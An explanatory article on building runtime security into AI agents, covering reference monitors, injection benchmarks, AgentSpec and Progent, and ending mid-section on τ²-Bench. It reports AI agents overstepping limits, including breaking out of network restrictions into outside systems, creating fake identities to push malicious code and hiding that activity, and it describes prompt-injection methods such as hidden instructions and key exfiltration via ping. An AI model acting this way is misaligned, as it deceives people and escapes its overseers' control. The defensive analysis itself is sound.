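# Building security into the operation of AI agents and multi-agent systems

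## What does it mean to build security into how an agent works?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions to complete a task. Besides giving bad answers, as a chatbot can, an agent with access to a mailbox and a file store can send the wrong file to the wrong person, often before anyone has looked at what it is doing. Securing an agent means keeping its actions within limits set by the people responsible for it. An agent can exceed those limits because an outsider tricks it or because it makes a mistake.

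One proposal is to build security into how agents operate by having software check each action before it takes effect, so that a misled agent can do little damage. Much of the thinking behind it comes from work on shared computers in the 1970s.

### An ordinary run

Maya asks her assistant to find the final March budget in her files and email it to Tom. A program around the model, called the harness, combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and Maya's message into a prompt. The tools are three functions, for searching her files, opening a file and sending an email. The model then produces text, which is either a reply to Maya or a tool call, a structured request to run one of the functions with particular arguments. Its first output is a request to search for "March budget". The harness runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and queries the model again. The model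 requests a file, receives its contents, and requests an email to Tom with the file attached. The run ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, such as "I've sent Tom the budget".

This cycle is called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's documentation for its own agent software describes the same steps. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls (Bolin, 2026), and the result of each call goes into the prompt for the next.

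Everything the model reads, including Maya's request and the contents of her files, therefore reaches it as one stream of text. The model's output is also only text, so no file opens and no email is sent until software outside the model carries out the model's request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, uses the term "action boundary" for the place where these requests take effect. The boundary is the set of interfaces through which an agent can reach or change anything protected, including files, commands, network connections and stored state such as a long-term memory. For Maya's assistant, it consists of three tools and whatever those tools can reach.

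### How a run goes wrong

Suppose the search also turns up a supplier's document containing an instruction, in white type on a white page, to forward every file in the folder to a given address before sending anything. This is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as placing instructions in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV instructing the screening system to approve them. Lecture slides from UT Austin cite a real case, EchoLeak, in which a single email made Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak files.

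The weakness lies in that single stream of text. The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security centre, points out that language models do not inherently distinguish instructions from data, and suggests thinking of a model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone else manipulates into using its legitimate authority for them. The hostile text does not have to look hostile. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which makes a bad request sound reasonable.

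An agent can do the same damage without an attacker. If Maya knows two Toms, the agent may choose the wrong one. A model may also invent a fact and act on it, and Wibowo and Polyzos (2025) observe in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that such an error then becomes a wrong payment or a corrupted database. Agents can also overreach to complete a task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recounts an incident at OpenAI in which agents under internal evaluation, with some of the model's safeguards switched off, got around their network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software packages. With no outsider directing them, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters while trying to complete their test tasks.

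Maya's assistant may also hand the file search to a second agent, or settle a meeting time with an agent that works for Tom. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as a network of two or more autonomous agents that make their own decisions, may hold private information, and interact through messages or by changing a shared environment, such as a common calendar. These agents often communicate in free-form language, so one agent's message can carry an injection into another's prompt. In delegation, one agent gives another a task and some authority to carry it out. The second agent, for example, needs access to Maya's files to search them.

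### The proposal

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues want developers to respond by "integrating security constraints into agents from the outset" instead of adding security afterwards. They compare this to ordinary cybersecurity's move from cleaning up infections towards systems that deny access unless a rule grants it. Wibowo and Polyzos likewise hold that developers must design safety and capability together at every stage. This principle is hard to disagree with, but it leaves open what the constraints are and what they should constrain.

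*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more definitely that developers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce the rules outside it, much as an operating system runs programs without assuming they are free of malicious code or bugs. The case for an agent's security should then hold for any model, even one with hidden faults from its training. A well-behaved model helps, but security must not depend on its good behaviour alone. By this standard, if the supplier's white text causes the model to request the forwarding of Maya's folder and the software blocks the request, no security violation has occurred.

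A policy is the set of rules for which actions and data flows are allowed. Maya's assistant, for example, might be allowed only to read one folder and send email to colleagues. An authorised user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can expand what it allows. Runtime enforcement means checking actions against the policy while the agent runs and blocking those that break it.

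### Where the ideas come from

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It feared that a user would write a program to seize control of the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for a panel of experts that if a system's designers had not planned for security from the start, there was "little chance that it can be made secure by retrofit".

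The panel's remedy was the reference monitor. Each time a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks a list of what the program's user may do, then permits or refuses the attempt. The list is like a table with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system always invoke it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

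Commercial machines of the time failed these requirements. The HIS 635's hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the time that the operating system was acting on the program's behalf. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. Anderson was also sceptical of "tiger teams", groups hired to break into systems. Such a team can find flaws, but if it fails to break in, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. Likewise, an agent that has withstood a round of test attacks may still be insecure.

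In an agent, the model takes the place of the user's program, and the tool call takes the place of the attempt to use a file. The reference monitor is whatever component permits or refuses each call according to the policy. It belongs to the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for it to be secure. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* puts the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the monitor in this base. The model, most tools and everything the tools return are outside it. Developers must treat the model as a possible attacker of the base, because it may send hostile requests to any interface it can reach.

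Three years after the Air Force study, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles that security engineers still cite. One of them, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, this means the reference monitor must check every relevant action before it takes effect, and a single route around the monitor removes the guarantee. Saltzer and Schroeder extended the requirement to start-up, recovery and maintenance. They were also skeptical of saving time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed. An agent that offers its user an "always allow" button runs that risk.

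Least privilege gives each program and user "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder's first reason for it was that it limits the damage from accidents and errors, so it suits agents that make mistakes as well as agents under attack. If Maya's assistant can open only the budget folder, the white text cannot make it open the medical records in the next folder.

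Under fail-safe defaults, another of the eight principles, designers list what is permitted and the system refuses everything else. If designers forget to permit something, they soon find out because legitimate work stops, whereas they may never notice that they forgot to forbid something.

Lists of permissions can still be too generous. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. The attacker hid instructions in a code file for the agent to read secret keys from the developer's machine and ping an address with the keys written into its name. Looking up the name delivered the keys to the attacker. The agent did not need unrestricted use of `ping`, so the design broke least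 privilege even though it required approval for many other commands.

Strict security can also prevent an agent from doing legitimate work. A monitor that refuses everything, for example, is perfectly secure but useless. Researchers therefore tend to report both the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached, and task success, which is the share of runs in which the agent completes the user's legitimate task.

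### Three places to build it in

"Built in" can refer to the model, to the harness, or to the infrastructure and protocols that agents share.

A developer can train the model to follow its instructions over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. Every product that uses the model then has this protection, and in Maya's run the model would read the white text and carry on with the budget. But the training only makes the model likely to resist, and it provides no explicit rule that anyone could inspect. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI considers prompt injection unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Determined attackers have kept finding ways around this kind of training.

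The harness enforces rules on tool calls. In Anthropic's agent software, a developer can block particular tools or attach a hook, which is the developer's own code that runs before a tool does and can reject the call. The model then receives a rejection message instead of a result, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed. Because the hook runs outside the model's context, injected text cannot override its rules unless the agent has a tool that can edit the hook. The settings need careful reading, because listing a tool as "allowed" only lets it run without a prompt for approval. Tools missing from the list remain available, subject to other settings.

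Codex runs commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment. Its harness describes the sandbox in the prompt to inform the model, but the sandbox itself enforces the restrictions. This enforcement covers only the command-line tool that Codex provides. Bolin writes that tools from outside servers must supply their own guardrails.

Shared infrastructure can apply a rule to every agent that uses it. Maya's company could set its mail server to refuse attachments to outside addresses, whichever agent or harness made the request. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues recommend such limits on permissions, resources, shared state and the protocols through which agents interact, because they cap the worst possible harm even when nobody has noticed the bad behaviour. These limits matter most for groups, since agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system.

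A shared protocol does not provide this protection by itself. Agent2Agent, a protocol Google released for communication between different companies' agents, includes mechanisms for secure communication but largely leaves developers to implement them correctly. Agents find one another through descriptions called agent cards. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues regard these cards as an attractive place to hide an injection because the receiving side usually trusts them.

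A reference monitor can span the harness and the infrastructure. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, it can consist of several enforcement points, such as a gateway in front of the tools and a proxy on outgoing network traffic, as long as together they cover every security-relevant action and the agent cannot bypass them.

Filtering is a different approach, in which a filter, often a second language model, reads incoming text and tries to catch injections before the agent sees them. Both a filter and a trained model have to judge wording, but the trained model does so while doing the task and needs no separate screen. A check in the harness or on the mail server examines the requested action instead, so it can refuse an outside address whether it came from the supplier's white text or a simple mix-up. A filter can't catch the confusion between the two Toms because there is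 no hostile text. An action check catches it only if the policy rules out the wrong Tom, and if both are colleagues, the check approves sending the budget to the wrong one.

Training, harness checks and infrastructure limits all act before the email leaves, whereas log review happens afterwards. Saltzer and Schroeder compared relying on records instead of prevention to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. The thief gets the papers, but the owner will see the damage. They noted that computer systems seldom relied on records this way, because a clever intruder can erase the traces. When several agents work together, harmful coordination may also look like normal conversation, even to someone who reads every message. Some losses cannot be reversed even after a reviewer finds them. Cancelling a leaked password stops further use of it but does not "unleak" it, as Schroeder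 de Witt and colleagues point out.

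## How much of the security can the model itself provide?

In the best version of Maya's run, the model reads the supplier's white text, ignores it, and emails the budget to Tom, so the monitor never has to step in. The leading models now behave this way in nearly every test because developers train them to. Developers also write rules into the prompt, and some have a second model review what the agent is about to do. All of these measures depend on a model's judgement, which is very good as of late 2026 but still sometimes fails.

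### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) that a model should rank instructions by their source. The developer's standing instructions, called the system prompt, rank highest, followed by the user's messages and then the results of tool calls. The researchers used examples to train a model to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as though it had never seen any that conflict. Maya's assistant should therefore send the same email it would have sent if the white text had not been on the page.

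Developers also train models on simulated attacks. Anthropic has described placing injections in simulated web pages during training and rewarding the model for refusing to comply. OpenAI trained another model to attack its browser agent and find injections that worked, so that the agent could be trained to resist them.

Ranking instructions by source works poorly when the user wants the agent to follow instructions it finds. If Maya asks her assistant to deal with the action items in Monday's minutes, the instructions in the minutes are the task. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that users normally give agents incomplete instructions and expect them to discover the rest while working. The model has to judge which of these discovered instructions Maya would endorse, often with little information about who wrote them. The paper therefore calls instruction ranking a "probabilistic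 at best" way to confine an agent.

### Written rules and model reviewers

The easiest measure is to write a rule in the system prompt, such as "never send attachments outside the company". This needs no retraining, and the rule can use words like "confidential" that would be hard to define in code. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, adding safety instructions to claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Anthropic saw a similar improvement with Claude Mythos 5.1, both for single requests and for longer conversations. But a chatbot's responses to harmful requests are weak evidence of whether an agent will follow a rule about attachments over a hundred tool calls. The model can also misread the rule or give it too little weight, because the rule is just more text in the prompt.

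A second model can act as a reviewer. Before carrying out a tool call, the harness shows the reviewer the call and some of what led to it, and the reviewer approves or refuses the call. The developer has to decide how much the reviewer should see. If it reads everything the agent read, the white text may mislead it too. If it sees only Maya's request and the proposed call, it is much less exposed but may lack context. For example, an email to an unfamiliar address looks suspicious to a reviewer that has not read Tom's message giving his new address.

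Reviewers can also be too cautious and block legitimate work. Anthropic's safety classifiers give some idea of the scale of this problem, although they screen for users' misuse in cybersecurity and biology and don't judge whether an agent has exceeded its task. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust. If so, many of the earlier blocks probably stopped legitimate work.

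### Measuring resistance to injection

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents on realistic tasks while planting injections in the data they read. It simulates an office, a bank, a travel service and a Slack workspace, each with working tools. It has 97 user tasks. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the benchmark can add text to that file telling the agent to transfer money to an attacker. Pairing the user tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security test cases.

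After each run, ordinary code inspects the simulated environment to see whether the bill got paid and whether the attacker got any money. Because an agent can pay both or neither, AgentDojo reports task success without an attack, task success under attack, and attack success rate. The benchmark is also designed so that other researchers can add new attacks and defences.

Such additions matter because fixed tests become too easy as models improve. Anthropic replaced an older injection benchmark after its models had nearly saturated it, TechFeed reports. The new benchmark, developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes, has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and the operation of graphical interfaces. Anthropic published results in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on tests of the new model. Attackers succeeded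 against Opus 5 in 0.2% of cases with one attempt and 2.0% with 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder.

Later models have held or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, without the additional safeguards Anthropic uses in production. However, it also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

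Attacks are much more likely to succeed when the attacker can try repeatedly. In February 2026, Anthropic published test results for Claude Opus 4.6 on four kinds of agent. In one set of tests, VentureBeat reported, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and the success rate rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, it was 57.1% by the 200th attempt. These tests differed from the later benchmark, so the fall to 2.0% is not a clean measure of progress.

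If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 17.8%, this gives about 95% after 15 attempts and almost 100% after 200. The measured 78.6% is lower, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. An average can therefore hide a weak spot where attacks reliably succeed, and an attacker who finds it will keep using it.

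An outsider who can email Maya can usually email her again, so the attack success rate after many attempts reflects her risk better than the rate after one. Even that rate covers only the attacks tested. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that persistent attackers who adapt to learned defences have repeatedly defeated them, first with image-recognition models and now with language models.

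### Overreach with no attacker

A model that ignores every injection can still go too far on its own user's behalf. The clearest public evidence is the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The report describes a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise in which seven models tried to solve challenges on two simulated networks, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet so they could download tools, and had the developers' cyber classifiers switched off to measure the models' full abilities.

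In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. An agent also left messages on GitHub, which hosts the project, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. The maintainer refused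 the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that they were trying to complete the task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope, but agents also overreached in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told them to avoid social engineering because it did not think such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training. It cannot say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere. Anthropic's later review was blunter, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

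The agents used internet access that AISI had given them and did not break out of its sandbox. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than anyone intended. He contrasts it with containment failures such as the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which agents defeated the controls around them.

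A false statement in the prompt can have similar results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A rule such as "attack only the simulated machines" gives little protection when the model has been misinformed about which machines are simulated. Such cases seem rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly by filtering for signs of internet access, and found no others of similar or worse severity.

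### How far training can reduce overreach

Training can make a large difference within months. In November 2026, Anthropic reported tests in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened to see whether models would take advantage. Pogorelec reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%. Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the models, so these figures don't estimate how often they overreach in ordinary work.

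They may also make the newer model look better than it is. Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity during automated audits. It judged that in 43% of transcripts the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this influence a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Until someone measures the effect, a company deploying the model can't tell how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% will carry over to its own systems.

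Newer models do not always behave better. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI caught the problem before release, but a business that relied only on the model's restraint would have needed every one of those tests to be good enough.

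Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), places human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must fail a task rather than work around a rule. Under the code, an agent that concluded AISI's challenge had no permitted solution should have stopped and reported that. No model had been trained on the draft when Microsoft published it, so nobody knows how well models would follow it. The code would also be harder to apply where no rule exists, and AISI had given its agents no explicit rule against social engineering.

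### Can trained behaviour be the only boundary?

Ambiguous instructions are one reason to doubt how much security the model itself can provide. "Email Tom the budget" does not specify which Tom, or whether to include the sheet of salary notes at the back of the file. A capable model will usually guess sensibly. But Maya's company cannot list those guesses in advance, so it cannot check them against what it wants to allow.

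Behaviour also varies with the input and from one model to the next. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on injection tests, but Anthropic found that it refused malicious agentic requests less often than any other model in the comparison. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons and got worse on tracking and surveillance. A company that depends on a model's good behaviour would have to retest it on its own kinds of task after every upgrade. AISI similarly concluded from its exercise that containment should not "depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries".

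Defenders of the model's role can reply that fixed rules don't account for meaning. A rule can check an address against a list, but it cannot easily detect whether a spreadsheet contains something Tom should not see, or whether a polite message is part of a fraud. The AISI case supports this. A policy that let agents contribute code on GitHub would have allowed the malicious proposal, because its form was ordinary. The maintainer stopped it by judging its purpose. AISI could have blocked GitHub altogether, but that would also have shut out agents with a good reason to use it.

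*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts part of this, since it grants that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy captures what users meant. It objects to relying on the model alone, and the figures above support that objection. If Maya's company never wants its patient records to leave the building, a mail server that blocks them is much better protection than a model with a 2% attack success rate. But no such rule can determine which Tom she meant, so for that the company has to rely on the model's judgement or have the assistant ask her.

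## How does a check inside the agent's loop decide on an action?

A fixed rule cannot work out which Tom Maya meant, but it can settle many narrower questions, such as whether a shop still owes a customer money. Suppose an online shop has an agent that answers customers, looks up orders and issues refunds. The shop gives its monitor this rule:

> Allow a refund if the order belongs to the logged-in customer and the amount is no more than that customer paid, minus anything already refunded. Refuse all other refunds.

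### One pass through the check

Lena has logged in and wants her money back for order 1042, a $60 kettle that arrived broken. The model produces a tool call, `issue_refund(order=1042, amount=60)`. The harness suspends the call and passes the tool's name and arguments to the monitor. The monitor looks up the order and finds that it is Lena's, that she paid $60, and that the shop has refunded nothing. Since 60 ≤ 60 − 0, it releases the call. The harness issues the refund, and the database records it.

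An hour later, Lena writes that no money has arrived, and the model requests the same refund again. The shop now owes her 60 − 60 = 0, so the monitor blocks the request. A check of the arguments alone would have allowed both calls. The harness must also finish one refund before it checks the next, because two identical requests checked at the same time would both pass.

A monitor can also alter a call, for example by cutting a request for $80 to the $60 the shop owes. The harness then has to report the change to the model, or the agent will promise Lena $80. The monitor can instead hold the call until a staff member decides. This suits cases the rule's author did not foresee, but it takes up staff time.

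*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model proposes actions and the host application authorises them. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that first tries each call on a copy of the system's state and lets the real call proceed only if the outcome is acceptable.

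The rejection message to the model should give the reason, such as "order 1042 has already been refunded in full", so that the agent can explain this to Lena instead of trying again. Agents often recover after a refusal. Kekatos and colleagues simulated missions with a planner that did not know the rules, and four in five runs with a refusal still reached an outcome that complied with the rules. But the check guarantees only that the forbidden call does not run, and an agent can keep repeating the request until it runs out of steps.

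### AgentSpec: trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is the event that makes the monitor look at it, a check, which is a list of conditions, and an enforcement step. In this language, the limit on refunds might look like this:

```
rule @limit_refund
trigger issue_refund
check
    !within_amount_owed
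enforce
    llm_self_examine
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the check describes the bad case. `within_amount_owed` is a predicate, a function that returns true or false, and a developer writes it in ordinary Python. It returns true for Lena's first request, so the rule does not apply and the refund goes ahead. It returns false for her second, so the monitor intervenes. A rule applies only when all its conditions hold, so the shop would use a separate rule to check who owns the order.

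AgentSpec offers four enforcement steps. `llm_self_examine` shows the model which rule it was about to break and has it plan something else. `stop` ends the whole task, which would leave Lena without an answer. `user_inspection` leaves the decision to a person, and `invoke_action` runs an action the developer chose in advance. In the paper's example, the rule requires the user's confirmation before the agent sends money to anyone who is not a verified family member.

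AgentSpec is built on LangChain, a common framework for writing agents. It can intervene before an action, after a result comes back, and when the agent marks the task as finished. If no rule applies, the action proceeds, so AgentSpec blocks only what someone thought to forbid. This is contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

Wang and colleagues first gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, with one handwritten rule per category. The agent tried to run code for 422 of the instructions, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs did not contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. The rules flagged about 91% of the remaining programs. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and found that about one in six were harmless.

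The rules stopped every hazardous task given to an agent controlling a household robot. Without them, the agent carried out 79% of the hazardous tasks in the worst category. The rules slightly reduced its success rate on safe tasks, from 58.6% to 54.3%. A driving agent obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios tested. Evaluating the conditions took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same kinds of risk that they then tested, so these are good results for known dangers.

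### Progent: permissions that can narrow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite default and blocks a tool call unless a rule allows it. A policy is a list of "allow" and "forbid" rules, each naming a tool and setting conditions on its arguments. The monitor applies the "forbid" rules first, then looks for a matching "allow" rule. If it blocks the call, the model receives a message with the reason and a suggestion to try other tools or arguments.

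A Progent rule for Lena's kettle could be `allow issue_refund when order == 1042 and amount <= 60`. Its conditions can compare arguments only with fixed values, so the rule cannot look up what the shop owes. Something else must supply those values and update them as the task goes on. Unless something removes the permission after the first refund, the rule will allow the second too.

Progent uses a language model to write an initial policy from the user's request and propose updates as results arrive. In the paper's example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent may only search for that email. The list requires reading recent emails and posting a summary to the user's own Slack account, so the model proposes permissions for those tools. Once the agent has looked up the account name, the model restricts posting to that account. One of the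 recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider.

This injection may mislead the model that proposes updates, so Progent does not let that model grant permissions by itself. *A(P)* is the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if *A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*, meaning that it allows nothing the old one refused. Changing the refund limit from $60 to $40 is a narrowing, and changing it to $80 is an expansion. A solver, a program that decides such logical questions exactly, compares the two policies for every tool. Narrowings take effect automatically and expansions need approval, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

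Progent cut the attack success rate on the AgentDojo injection benchmark from 39.9% to 1.0% without much loss of task success. On Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The remaining failures mostly involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. The agent in these tests ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was much easier to fool than current ones. With Claude Sonnet 4, the attack success rate on AgentDojo was 6.8% without Progent and 0.5% with it.

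In the main experiments, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee about expansions did not produce these figures. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything hostile. That policy alone reduced attack success to 2.5%. When a careful person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so such reviews need not take long.

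*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax its rules. The solver ensures that such a change triggers a request for approval, but someone may approve it without reading it. Progent also does not stop attacks that stay within the task's permissions, such as a page that persuades a travel agent to book one legitimate hotel over another. The researchers excluded two such attacks from their AgentDojo tests.

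The shop faces a further difficulty because Progent assumes that the person making the request is honest. Here that person is a customer, who may ask for money the shop does not owe. The shop would therefore rely on what Progent calls generic policies, which an organisation writes itself. No policy derived from a conversation can override what they forbid. For example, a generic policy could forbid every refund above $100.

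### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists worked out the limits of such monitors long before language models. Some of this work concerned inlined reference monitors, which Úlfar Erlingsson and Fred Schneider used in 2000 to enforce Java's access rules. They used a tool to rewrite the application so that it performed the checks itself before each sensitive operation, instead of running the monitor as a separate program. A developer can similarly insert a readable rule into an agent's harness, though not into the model's weights. Progent offers this option by wrapping each tool in a function that checks the policy before the tool runs.

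Wherever the check sits, it has access to what the agent has done so far and what it is about to do, but not to what the agent will do later or would have done with different data. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that, because of these limits, monitors that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, which are rules of the form "nothing bad happens".

If a run breaks a safety property, it does so by some step *i*, and no continuation of the first *i* steps can repair it. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is such a rule, since an excessive refund breaks it at a definite moment. A halting monitor needs a definite moment to act on, because if it waited for a later step to repair the violation, the program might stop first and leave the rule broken.

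A safety property can still depend on earlier actions. Schneider's example is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, where it permits everything, and moves to the second when the program first reads a file. From then on it blocks every message. A monitor for agents can track where data came from in the same way.

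A check needs this memory because a series of harmless-looking calls can add up to a violation. In a scenario from Kekatos and colleagues, an agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, and then amends the cargo notes to mention ammunition. Each call could be legitimate on its own, but flying ammunition across the line under a medical marking is not. They argue that AgentSpec and Progent miss such violations because they check one call at a time. This criticism fits most of the rules people have written for these systems, but it fits AgentSpec itself less well, because its predicates receive the whole run so far.

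Monitors that can edit actions are more powerful than those that can only halt. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) covers monitors that suppress an action and let the program continue, monitors that insert actions of their own, and monitors that do both. In their account, a good monitor's output must obey the policy (soundness), and a run that already obeyed the policy must keep its meaning (transparency). A monitor that refuses every action is sound but not transparent, because it also blocks runs that obeyed the policy.

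Suppose the shop requires an entry in its accounts for every refund. The rule is broken between the refund and the entry, but the next step can repair it, so the rule is not a safety property. A halting monitor must either forbid all refunds or risk the agent stopping between the two steps. An editing monitor can hold the refund until the agent requests the entry and then carry out both, or it can write the entry itself.

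This extra power helps agents less than it helps many other programs. Ligatti and colleagues point out that if a program needs a value back from an action before it can continue, a monitor cannot delay that action without changing the program's behaviour. An agent nearly always needs that value, because the model reads each result before choosing its next call.

Monitors cannot enforce some useful requirements. For example, the shop would presumably want every customer with a valid claim to get a refund eventually. A halting monitor could never detect a violation of this rule, because however long the agent has delayed, it could still pay tomorrow. A five-day deadline would make a violation detectable, but halting the agent on the fifth day would not pay Lena. An editing monitor could issue the refund itself, but only if it could determine that her claim was valid, which is the judgement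 the shop uses the agent to make.

Secrecy is difficult for another reason. A single run cannot show whether the agent's replies reveal anything about other customers, because that depends on how the replies would have differed if those customers' data had been different. Schneider's solution is to enforce a stricter rule that a monitor can check, such as the ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor then also blocks some messages that would have revealed nothing.

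### Do checks help the agent finish its work?

The AgentSpec and Progent experiments treat lower task success as a tradeoff for security. Customer service is a good setting for testing whether security has to lower task success, because following the rules is part of the job. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) simulates customer service with one language model as the customer and another as the agent. The agent has a written policy and tools to read and change a database. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, 115 retail tasks and 114 telecom tasks. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has to take actions, such as switching off a phone's airplane mode.

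*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) explains that in the airline and retail tasks, the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. Often the right outcome is to change nothing. For example, if a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the policy, the agent has to refuse.

Two studies from 2026 added checks to agents on this benchmark, with seemingly opposite results. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied the airline tasks, where the tools carry out any properly formed request, even those the policy forbids. In 78% of the observed failures, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

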